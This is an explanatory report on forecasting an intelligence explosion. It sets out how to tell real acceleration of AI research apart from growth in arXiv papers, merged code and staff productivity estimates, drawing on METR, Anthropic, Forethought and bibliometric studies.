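# Telling faster AI research from more papers, code and submissions when forecasting an intelligence explosion

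## What counts as progress and what only counts as output

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that each gain speeds up the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, spells out that the process has to repeat, which Good left implicit. Each system has to build a successor that is better at building successors.

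Good began with a machine that already outdoes everyone. Forecasters today are looking at an earlier stage, in which AI systems do part of the work of AI R&D and people do the rest. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, defines AI R&D as the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It covers thinking up hypotheses, designing and running experiments, writing code, collecting data and designing chips that make AI better. A takeoff forecast estimates how fast AI capability will rise once AI does much of this work, and anyone making one would like to know whether AI is already speeding the work up.

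The outputs that are easiest to count are also the ones AI has made easy to produce. Mathematicians posted about twice as many combinatorics preprints in July 2026 as in January, according to METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Combinatorics may have advanced faster over those months, but the count can't show whether it did, and METR warns against using it as an index of discoveries. Counts of code and bug reports have the same problem.

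### The chain from inputs to faster research

Research turns inputs into results in several steps, and most indicators catch only one of them.

- Inputs are the people, the AI labour and the computing power that go into research. Headcounts and R&D budgets measure them.
- Activity is what the inputs do: experiments running, agents at work, tasks that researchers hand over to AI. Outsiders see little of this unless a company publishes its records or surveys its staff.
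- Artifacts are the countable products of research work, such as a paper, a merged code change, a bug report or a contest entry. A count of artifacts that someone uses as a stand-in for progress is a volume proxy.
- Discoveries are advances in public knowledge, and METR includes new inventions and more efficient versions of known algorithms. Lists of solved problems track them. So do fixed-target record series, the dated histories of best results on one unchanged task with an unchanged way of scoring.
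- Better models show up in a capability index (a single score estimated from many benchmarks), in a time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time) and in effective compute.
- Faster research closes the loop. Better models supply more useful AI labour, which goes back in as an input. Labour uplift measures this link, and so, less directly, does a rise in the pace at which models improve.

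Effective compute measures progress itself. A developer can improve a model by training it with more computing power, or by finding a method that gets the same performance from less. Such a method is called a compute multiplier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes effective compute as training compute times the compute multiplier. A laboratory that triples its training compute in a year and halves the compute it needs for a given performance has raised its effective compute sixfold.

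Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. For an uplift of ten, Cotra suggests picturing researchers who live through ten days while one day passes outside. A tenfold uplift is worth more than ten times the staff, because ten people working on one problem do not get ten times as much done. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay on the effect of one model at the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes labour uplift from the speed-up in AI progress. A given speed-up in progress requires a much larger speed-up in labour, because computing power also limits what researchers can find out.

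### Where a rise can stop

If a laboratory gives every researcher a team of coding agents, its AI labour jumps, but testing the agents' ideas still takes computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes labour and compute as each limiting the other's usefulness, because researchers need compute to learn which ideas work, and without researchers there is nothing worth running. Unless the laboratory also buys more chips, many of the new ideas will wait to be tested.

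The agents will certainly produce more code. How much more research that amounts to depends on what the code is for and how much of the job was coding to begin with. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates a substantial uplift from Anthropic's code figures, but starts by cautioning that eight times the code is not eight times the research. The number of artifacts and the rate of discovery can also diverge across whole fields. METR found that, up to August 2026, reports of software vulnerabilities had climbed sharply while seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency showed no clear change of slope. METR offers several possible reasons, including that people spent far more on AI for finding vulnerabilities and that AI companies keep their own algorithmic gains secret. The cause of the gap is therefore unclear, and the gap is a weak basis for concluding that AI does nothing for algorithms.

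A real discovery may still do little for the next model. Most solved mathematics problems have no bearing on how to train one. Even when a discovery does bear on training, training as a whole improves less than the part the discovery applies to. METR cites a May 2025 announcement from Google DeepMind about how AlphaEvolve, its system for discovering algorithms, had helped its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve sped up one important piece of the code by 23%, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1%, so recording the 23% alone would greatly overstate the effect on the model. The two figures are consistent if that piece took up about a twentieth of the training time.

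The tasks that AI models cannot yet do limit how much better models speed up research. Toner and colleagues explain this with Amdahl's law from computer science, under which the slow parts of a process limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 80% of research work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. New bottlenecks can also appear. In the workshop's "expanding pie" model, researchers keep finding that progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot automate, so humans stay central even if progress is very rapid. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) names two major obstacles: the fixed stock of computing power for experiments, and the months that training runs can take. It argues that better algorithms could ease both.

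The chain can also mislead in the other direction. Models may improve faster because a company bought more chips, without anyone getting better at research. Or research may speed up inside companies while public records show no change. Toner and colleagues note that usage data from inside companies reflect real work but lag behind events, and that companies may not want to share them. Outside investigators who get access face limits on what they can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

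### Level, growth and acceleration

Even with a perfect measure of capability, people can still make a mistake, because they use "fast progress" to mean three different things. Suppose three research programmes are each scored on effective compute in arbitrary units. The figures in brackets show how many times each score doubled during the year.

| Year | High level, same gain each year | Steady exponential growth | Rising growth rate |
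|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,100 (0.14) | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| 2 | 1,200 (0.13) | 4 (1) | 8 (2) |
| 3 | 1,300 (0.12) | 8 (1) | 64 (3) |
| 4 | 1,400 (0.11) | 16 (1) | 1,024 (4) |

The high-level programme leads in every row, but its growth rate is the lowest and is falling. If the same pattern continues for one more year, the programme with the rising growth rate will be above 32,000 and the high-level programme will be at 1,500. The rivals would look unimpressive to anyone who compared only what each programme can do today.

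Steady exponential growth can look like acceleration. It adds 1 unit, then 2, then 4, then 8, so its curve bends upward on an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, it is a straight line. AI R&D acceleration means that this line gets steeper, so AI capability improves at a higher rate than it did in some stated earlier period. METR therefore looks for changes of slope in its records of discovery, and takes January 2026 as the possible date of such a change, or breakpoint.

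AI was already improving exponentially before it did much of its own research. Forethought's 2025 report cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is one and a half doublings a year, or a factor of 2.8. If this pace had continued, efficiency would have kept multiplying by 2.8 each year without any acceleration. Twice the pace would mean three doublings a year, or a factor of 8.

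The baseline is uncertain. Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time ran from 5 to 14 months. A forecaster who measured a doubling time of 6 months today could not tell from this estimate alone whether progress had sped up from 8 months or slowed from 5.

A rising growth rate also doesn't have to take capability to infinity at a finite date. In some models of self-improvement it does, and critics find this easy to attack, but Forethought's 2026 paper shows that growth can outpace every exponential and still be finite at every date. In the last column of the table, for example, each year brings one more doubling than the year before, and the score is finite in every year. Forecasters need to estimate how far the growth rate will rise before something stops it.

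### What happened with computer chips

Research effort can grow much faster than the progress it produces. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a chip. Keeping up that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They studied a range of industries, products and firms, and found rising effort and falling research productivity everywhere they looked.

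If 18 times the effort produces the same pace of progress, each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much as a predecessor did. Someone who had measured the chip industry's progress by counting its researchers, or anything each researcher produces at a steady rate, would have reported an enormous acceleration, even though chips kept improving at the same exponential rate.

For AI, this means that some growth in research labour only keeps progress going at the same rate. Papers, code and even useful work can all increase while models improve no faster than before. But the chip precedent is limited because research effort grew gradually. An 18-fold rise over roughly 45 years is between 6% and 7% a year, and at that rate effort takes about 36 years to grow tenfold. AI could increase research labour tenfold far more abruptly, and the history of chips doesn't show what effect that would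 have.

A better AI model can help with the research that produces the next model, in a way that a denser chip cannot help design the next chip. Forethought's 2025 report argues that AI could therefore escape the pattern. It compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort, and finds that software probably improves faster. In its model, that is enough for AI researchers to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The conclusion depends on an uncertain measure of software progress and on how much compute and training time hold research back, so the report makes a compounding speed-up plausible but does not show that one has begun.

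### Three hypotheses

Forecasters need evidence that distinguishes between three possibilities. The first is that AI produces more papers, code and submissions, and perhaps more discoveries in some fields, while models keep improving at the old rate. The second is that AI raises the rate of improvement once, and it rises no further. The third, and the only one that is an intelligence explosion, is that faster progress produces better AI researchers, who raise the rate again, and the speed-up compounds. Forethought's 2026 paper also allows for the milder outcomes, in which self-improvement multiplies the speed of progress by some amount or soon stops.

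Suppose progress, in the table's units, starts at one doubling a year. If only output increases, four years bring 1, 1, 1 and 1 doublings. A one-off speed-up might give 1, 2, 2 and 2, and a compounding one 1, 2, 3 and 4. A score that starts at 1 would then reach 16, 128 or 1,024 by the end of the fourth year. But at the end of the second year, both kinds of speed-up give a score of 8. A single rise in the growth rate, however well measured, is therefore evidence against the output-only hypothesis but does almost nothing to distinguish the other two.

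Labour uplift does not cleanly separate a one-off speed-up from a compounding one either. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so sustaining a higher pace without extra growth in compute requires an uplift that keeps growing. If uplift rose once and then stayed level, progress would speed up for a while and then slow. A company could therefore report that its AI helps more every quarter and still be seeing a one-off speed-up. If uplift grows faster than ideas get harder to find, the speed-up compounds, and Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, within a year.

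Toner and colleagues doubt that data will settle the matter in advance. At their workshop, people who expected an explosion and people who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence against them. If AI failed at a task, the first group could call it a software problem that better tools would soon fix, while the second could call it the bottleneck. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down beforehand what each hypothesis rules out. The hypothesis that AI only increases output rules out a steeper trend in model improvement that extra computing power can't explain. The hypothesis of a one-off speed-up allows one such steepening but rules out any further ones, and the hypothesis of a compounding speed-up rules out a long stretch at a constant new pace.

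## Counting papers and conference submissions

Researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post papers on arXiv, a free online repository, without waiting for peer review. Its monthly submission totals are easy to look up. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a notice on arXiv's blog, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the last two. If every paper contained the same amount of discovery, these fields would now be making discoveries about twice as fast as in 2024.

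But the number of papers can rise without any more discovery. More people may post, because a field has grown or because they used to publish elsewhere. Each author may sign more papers. Authors may split one study into several papers (salami slicing) or write up results they would once have left unpublished. And if writing takes less effort, the same research can yield more papers. Gault (2026), who covered the surge for the news site 404 Media, reports that arXiv has seen more thin, narrow papers, more sliced studies and many more dense, AI-written papers, and that a fairly small group of authors sends in many of the weak ones.

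Avasthi (2026) argues in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To* that a single figure with its data, a negative result or a dead end can help another laboratory long before a polished paper would have appeared. Some of the extra small papers may therefore contain knowledge that researchers used to keep to themselves, but a count of papers gives a dead end the same weight as a breakthrough.

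Suppose a field goes from publishing 100 papers a year to 200, while the share that are useful falls from 10% to 6%. The number of papers has doubled, but the number of useful ones has risen by only a fifth, from 10 to 12. Readers now have to go through nearly 17 papers on average to find a useful one, up from 10. If the share had fallen below 5%, the field would have produced fewer useful papers than before, despite publishing twice as many.

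### How fast the counts are growing

Monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics, the branch of mathematics that deals with counting and arranging things, roughly doubled in half a year. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* gives 377 submissions for January 2026, close to the 2025 monthly average of 368, and 743 for July. Universities can't have trained twice as many combinatorialists in that time, so either the existing ones posted more papers each or people from outside the field began posting.

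Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026, according to Avasthi, while other categories doubled. Gault gives the sixfold figure for computer science as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with a total that only doubled. Some of the growth in the AI category may come from relabelling. A paper can carry several category labels, and someone who uses a language model to study medical records may now add the AI label to work that would once have been submitted under other categories.

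The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham had looked for an acceleration a few months earlier and found little. His post *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv* compares growth in 2022–2024 with growth in 2024–2026. Annual growth rose from 14% to 19% in economics and from 9% to 14% in statistics. In machine learning, where he had expected the biggest jump, it was 18% in both periods. His findings are consistent with the surge if most of it came later. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* reports that arXiv first passed 30,000 submissions in a month in March 2026. Six months later, the monthly total was above 40,000.

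Counting papers by the wrong date can also create an apparent surge. Peter Woit, in the blog post *Looks Like it is Happening…*, searched arXiv for papers in theoretical high-energy physics and found 780 for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025. In the following weeks the numbers were close to double those of a year before. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, repeated the search and noticed that arXiv's default setting dates each paper by its latest version, so a 2020 paper revised in December 2025 counts towards December 2025 instead of 2020. When Chang switched to the original submission date, the doubling largely disappeared. The default setting always inflates recent months relative to earlier ones, because authors have had less time to revise those papers and so move them to a later month.

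arXiv's rules have changed too. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to find an established author to endorse them. Since October 1 nobody may submit more than two papers in a calendar month. October nevertheless set a new record of 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap applies only to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns. All these rules tend to hold the count down, and a fall in some later month could reflect the rules and nothing about research.

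Conference figures are harder to compare from year to year. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading machine-learning conferences, received 7,243 submissions for 2024. For 2026, ICLR's *Downloads 2026* (2026) lists 5,513 programme items rather than submissions, and that number depends on how much the organisers accept. Submission figures can also count the same work more than once. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions*, by Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues (2026), describes a growing problem at another large AI conference, where authors send identical or very similar papers to several venues at once without disclosing it. At journals, submissions through ScholarOne, a widely used system for handling manuscripts, were 33% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog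 about academic publishing.

### What the papers contain

If authors were splitting the same work across more papers, each paper would contain less. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) checked for this in June 2026, using about 20 years of arXiv records and the full text of about 70,000 papers sampled at random within each category and year. The papers fell into three overlapping groups: mathematics and other theoretical fields, economics and finance, and AI with the natural sciences. To measure results, Brand counted figures, tables and, in theoretical work, formal statements such as theorems and lemmas.

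Results per paper stayed flat, and in theoretical work so did results per 10,000 words. The number of papers in the AI category more than quadrupled in recent years, while growth picked up in only a few other categories, and only slightly and recently.

A flat number of results per paper is evidence against slicing, where the same work is split into more papers, and also against the idea that AI has made each paper richer. Total output can still have grown, because a field that posts twice as many papers with the same number of theorems in each has posted twice as many theorems. It hasn't necessarily discovered twice as much, since, as Brand notes, a language model could break one big theorem into several dull ones.

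Brand also found that authors who were already on arXiv before 2020 have appeared on noticeably more papers since late 2022. But when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per author was nearly flat. Larger teams explain the difference. If four researchers who each used to write one paper alone start signing one another's papers, each is now listed on four papers, although the group's total output is still four.

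Quality did not visibly improve either. Brand had the AI model GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs and GPT-5.5 recheck a random subset. Brand reasoned that if mathematicians were already using AI to check their work before posting it, errors that an AI can catch should have become rarer. The error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than in earlier years, and some of the errors were simple algebra slips. The share of papers that link to their code rose, especially in computer science and the natural sciences, but did not jump after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

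The subject matter did change. More than 40% of the computer science papers in the sample mention language models, and abstracts in natural language processing quickly became more alike after ChatGPT's release. Brand suggests that the largest effect of language models on open academic science so far may be more research about language models. The AI category also grows when researchers change topic, so its growth does not by itself show that AI research is getting faster. However, Brand's comparisons of abstracts and proofs end in 2025, so they miss the surge of 2026.

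### Cheaper writing

The best evidence on output per author comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences). To detect AI writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that showed signs of AI help, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after adoption. They left out core AI fields because these were growing quickly anyway.

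Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. It rose most among people for whom writing in English is probably hardest. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained between 43.0% and 89.3%, depending on the repository, while authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 23.7% and 46.2%. Names are only a rough guide to someone's first language, but the pattern suggests that easier writing accounts for a good part of the increase. Scientists still use AI heavily for reading and writing. In a study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that these tasks made up over half of the average scientist's messages about science.

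Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole rise. Someone who posts five papers in a year gives the detector five chances to find AI writing, so the date of "adoption" may partly pick out people who were entering a busy period anyway. The detector also misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text. Both the tools and how people use them have changed since June 2024. Liang, Manning and colleagues (2025) studied 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 and estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science and up to 9% in mathematics. The jump in combinatorics came almost two years later.

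AI also made polished writing a worse guide to good research. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract's language by the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a proxy for merit. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with them. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 ICLR submissions. Reviewers who used polished writing as a shortcut for judging papers can no longer rely on it, and they now have more papers to judge.

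### Limits on reading and testing

Even good papers may do less for a subject when there are too many to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject, they compared the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers with the next year's ranking. The correlation between the two was 0.25 when a subject had 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 when it had 100,000, so the leading papers mostly kept their places in the larger subjects. Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers fall back on well-known papers, and that when many new ideas arrive at once, they keep one another from catching on.

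They also used a measure of disruption, which is high when later work cites a paper without citing the work that paper built on. The proportion of papers in the top 5% on this measure fell from 8.8% in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.6% in fields with 100,000. The larger fields had a hundred times as many papers but about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, roughly 600 instead of 88. So the study supports discounting paper counts heavily, but it gives less support to the idea that extra papers bring a field to a halt.

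Chu and Evans can't rule out other causes. Fields tend to grow as they age, and older fields may have fewer upsets left, although they still found an effect of size after allowing for time. Citations also measure attention, so they could fail to reflect discoveries that most of a field's members overlook. The fields in the study grew over decades, so it is unclear what effect doubling in six months would have.

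Testing is another limit. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Of those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking what the AI produced.

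The survey relied on online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. A backlog can also grow while discovery speeds up, since a laboratory can test more ideas than before and still fall behind. But if scientists think up hypotheses three times as fast and test them only 20% faster, confirmed results will rise by about 20% at most, unless AI also helps them choose better hypotheses. The number of papers that propose ideas or analyse existing data can grow much faster than that.

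### Correcting the count

Multiplying the number of papers by the average number of results per paper corrects for researchers splitting the same work into more papers, as long as the results stay the same size. But researchers can split theorems and add figures almost as easily as they can split papers, so a forecaster needs to define a result in advance and have someone read a sample of the papers.

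Later reuse is closer to what matters, because it shows that other researchers found the work worth building on. But it takes time to measure, and the combinatorics papers of July 2026 will not have a full year of citations until July 2027. Citation counts also inflate. If a field doubles its papers and reference lists stay the same length, it produces twice as many citations, so the average paper can keep its citation count without being any more useful. AI may also change which papers get cited, since Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters cite work that is on average 0.379 years younger. New papers could then collect citations earlier than old ones did and look better at the same age.

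Replication tests whether a result is right, but not whether it is important. In laboratory sciences, it can also take as long as the original work. A link to code is a weak substitute, because the code may not run. Brand's method of putting old and new proofs through the same checker takes less effort and holds them to the same standard, but it works only where a machine can check the work.

Acceptance by a journal or conference is a good filter only if the standard stays constant, which is unlikely when submissions surge. A conference with room for 2,000 papers that goes from 8,000 submissions to 16,000 has to cut its acceptance rate from 25% to 12.5%, even if the papers are just as good as before. Tired reviewers could have the opposite effect by letting weak papers through. arXiv's September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, even though arXiv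 only screens papers, which is much less work than reviewing them.

A forecaster can hold the standard fixed by giving the same expert graders a mix of papers from different years with the dates hidden, but this takes a lot of grading. In a large field with the proportions from the earlier example, graders who read 500 papers from each year might find 50 useful ones in the first year and 30 in the second. Since the number of papers doubled, the best estimate is that useful output rose by 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 85%. To rule out no change, the graders would need about 2,850 papers from each year. For comparison, mathematicians posted only about 4,400 combinatorics papers in all of 2025.

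## Code output and staff estimates of productivity

AI companies write code to build their next models, so code output is closer to AI research than a count of papers is. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with a model called Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI.

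Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also expects the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than the poll result. The 80% figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the lines not attributed to Claude come from automatic code generators rather than people.

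The baseline for the eightfold figure is slightly unclear, because Anthropic's article uses 2024 in the body and 2021–2025 in the introduction. Lines per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024 and started rising in 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and lower the multiple. The figure is also a mean, as Kwa points out. If nine engineers in ten merged as much as before and the tenth merged 71 times as much, the mean would still rise eightfold.

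In September 2026 Anthropic released a measure closer to research itself, saying that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). This figure is from a later month than the 80% and has a different definition, but the gap between them suggests that Claude writes a lot of code for projects that people still direct.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

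AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In a 2025 trial by METR, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and others without it. They added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same functionality, Anthropic's engineers are producing 4.4 times as much functionality, not eight times. This correction is rough because the ratio comes from ten people using much older models.

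People also use AI to write code they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. Anthropic describes a more valuable case from April 2026, in which Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic could have assigned someone to this work earlier and hadn't, which suggests that it thought the fixes were worth less than four years of an engineer's time. Counting them as four years of output would therefore overstate their value.

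In 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code would have little value. A reader objected that engineers at good companies are responsible for the code they merge, so its quality shouldn't fall much. That may well be true, but even a well-written tool has little value if hardly anyone needs it.

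Suppose, as a simple model, that engineers do the most useful work first, so that after *q* units of code the next unit is worth 1/*q*. Going from 1 unit to 8 then adds the area under the curve 1/*q* between those points, which is ln 8, or about 2.1, compared with 7 if each added unit were worth 1. The proportional increase in total value depends on what the original unit was worth. If it was worth 1, total value roughly triples, from 1 to 3.1. If it was worth 3, because the earliest code was essential, total value rises by about 70%.

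In this model, each doubling of code adds the same amount of value, ln 2, or about 0.7. If code output grows exponentially, the number of merged lines could therefore curve steeply upward for years while useful output rises in a straight line. The real rate at which value diminishes is unknown, and 1/*q* is only an illustration.

Merged lines have already passed review, so the eightfold figure doesn't include code waiting for approval. But if engineers review eight times as many lines in the same number of hours, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a new bottleneck, and it now has Claude read every proposed change too. When the company tested this reviewer on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Reviewers' strictness also matters a great deal. According to METR's *Notes*,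 a running list of its research updates, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in a well-known coding benchmark.

Finally, faster coding helps most where coding was holding research up. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that its acceleration was concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents were uneven even within engineering. They handled most checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running finished models). If difficult code is delaying a project, producing much more easy code will do little to finish it sooner.

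### What the eightfold figure implies about researchers

These objections rule out an eightfold gain in research, but the true gain could still be large. Kwa's note *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* estimates the labour uplift from coding agents alone.

Kwa starts with a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function. Research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Let β be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and *M* the factor by which code output has grown. If AI helps with nothing except code, then

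labour uplift = *M*^β.

Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median answer among the people Kwa asked. With *M* = 8, labour uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

Cobb-Douglas makes a specific assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. The more general CES ("constant elasticity of substitution") function sets this with a parameter, σ. At σ = 0, more code is useless without more of the other work, and vice versa. At σ = 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values code substitutes for other work more easily. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so Kwa tried a range.

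| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute, researchers who can code faster move their time elsewhere. To have produced eight times the code, they would then have needed AI to speed up each hour of coding enormously, which frees a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up per hour would explain the same output.

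The near-exact cancellation is a coincidence of the number 8. Near σ = 1, a small change in σ changes the logarithm of the uplift by approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (change in σ).

The part in square brackets is zero when ln *M* = 2, or *M* = e² ≈ 7.39. At *M* = 8 it is only 0.08, so with β at one half, raising σ by 1 changes the logarithm of the uplift by 0.02, and the uplift itself by about 2%. If code output reached 30 times the baseline, the logarithm would change by 0.6 and the estimate would depend heavily on σ, so forecasters can't count on this method to work as well for later figures.

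The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa holds fixed but says a fuller analysis should vary. If researchers used to spend 70% of their time coding, eight times as much code implies an uplift of 4.3. If they spent a third of their time coding, the uplift is 2, and if they spent less, it is lower. Anthropic could narrow the estimate by publishing how its researchers divided their time before they had coding agents.

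Kwa also tests a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, as the OpenAI results suggest. The uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Also correcting for longer code, using the factor of 1.83 from METR's trial, lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08. But Kwa doubts that the correction should be so large. Lines per person were 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that newer models are not much wordier, so most of the later growth should be added functionality. Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5 and notes that help with non-coding work would raise it.

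Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, an eightfold increase in output is only about 2.7 times as much useful code. The square root of that is 1.6, well below 2.

Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers spend their time well. If other work were a strict bottleneck and researchers divided their time sensibly, code output could at most have doubled, however much AI sped up coding. It rose eightfold, so Kwa concludes that other work can't be a strict bottleneck. A sceptic can accept the same arithmetic but conclude that other work is a bottleneck and that researchers are merging code with little research value, and line counts alone can't show which conclusion is right. Researchers might merge such code because working with coding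 agents is fun, as Kwa concedes. Some of the code probably also goes into products that Anthropic sells, which is a sensible use of engineers' time but doesn't help train the next model.

### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys avoid the problem of valuing code by asking researchers how much AI helps them, but their answers can be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about 20%. AI actually made them take about 20% longer.

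The slowdown is out of date, because the models were those of early 2025 and Kwa attributes part of the effect to inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share. The gap between 48 and 72 minutes is more relevant today, because it means the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, the correct figure would be about 2.7 rather than four. There is no particular reason to expect the same error, but the calculation gives some idea of how far off a sincere estimate could be.

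According to Kwa, METR could not repeat the randomised trial with newer models because by 2026 developers so strongly preferred working with AI. Such a trial needs people who will work without AI on randomly chosen tasks. If they hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial measures only the remaining tasks and understates the benefit.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. That is a rise of 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, so they did not expect the gains to accelerate. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group it looked at, and METR suspects that they had an earlier trial in mind. METR's early look at what respondents had published suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

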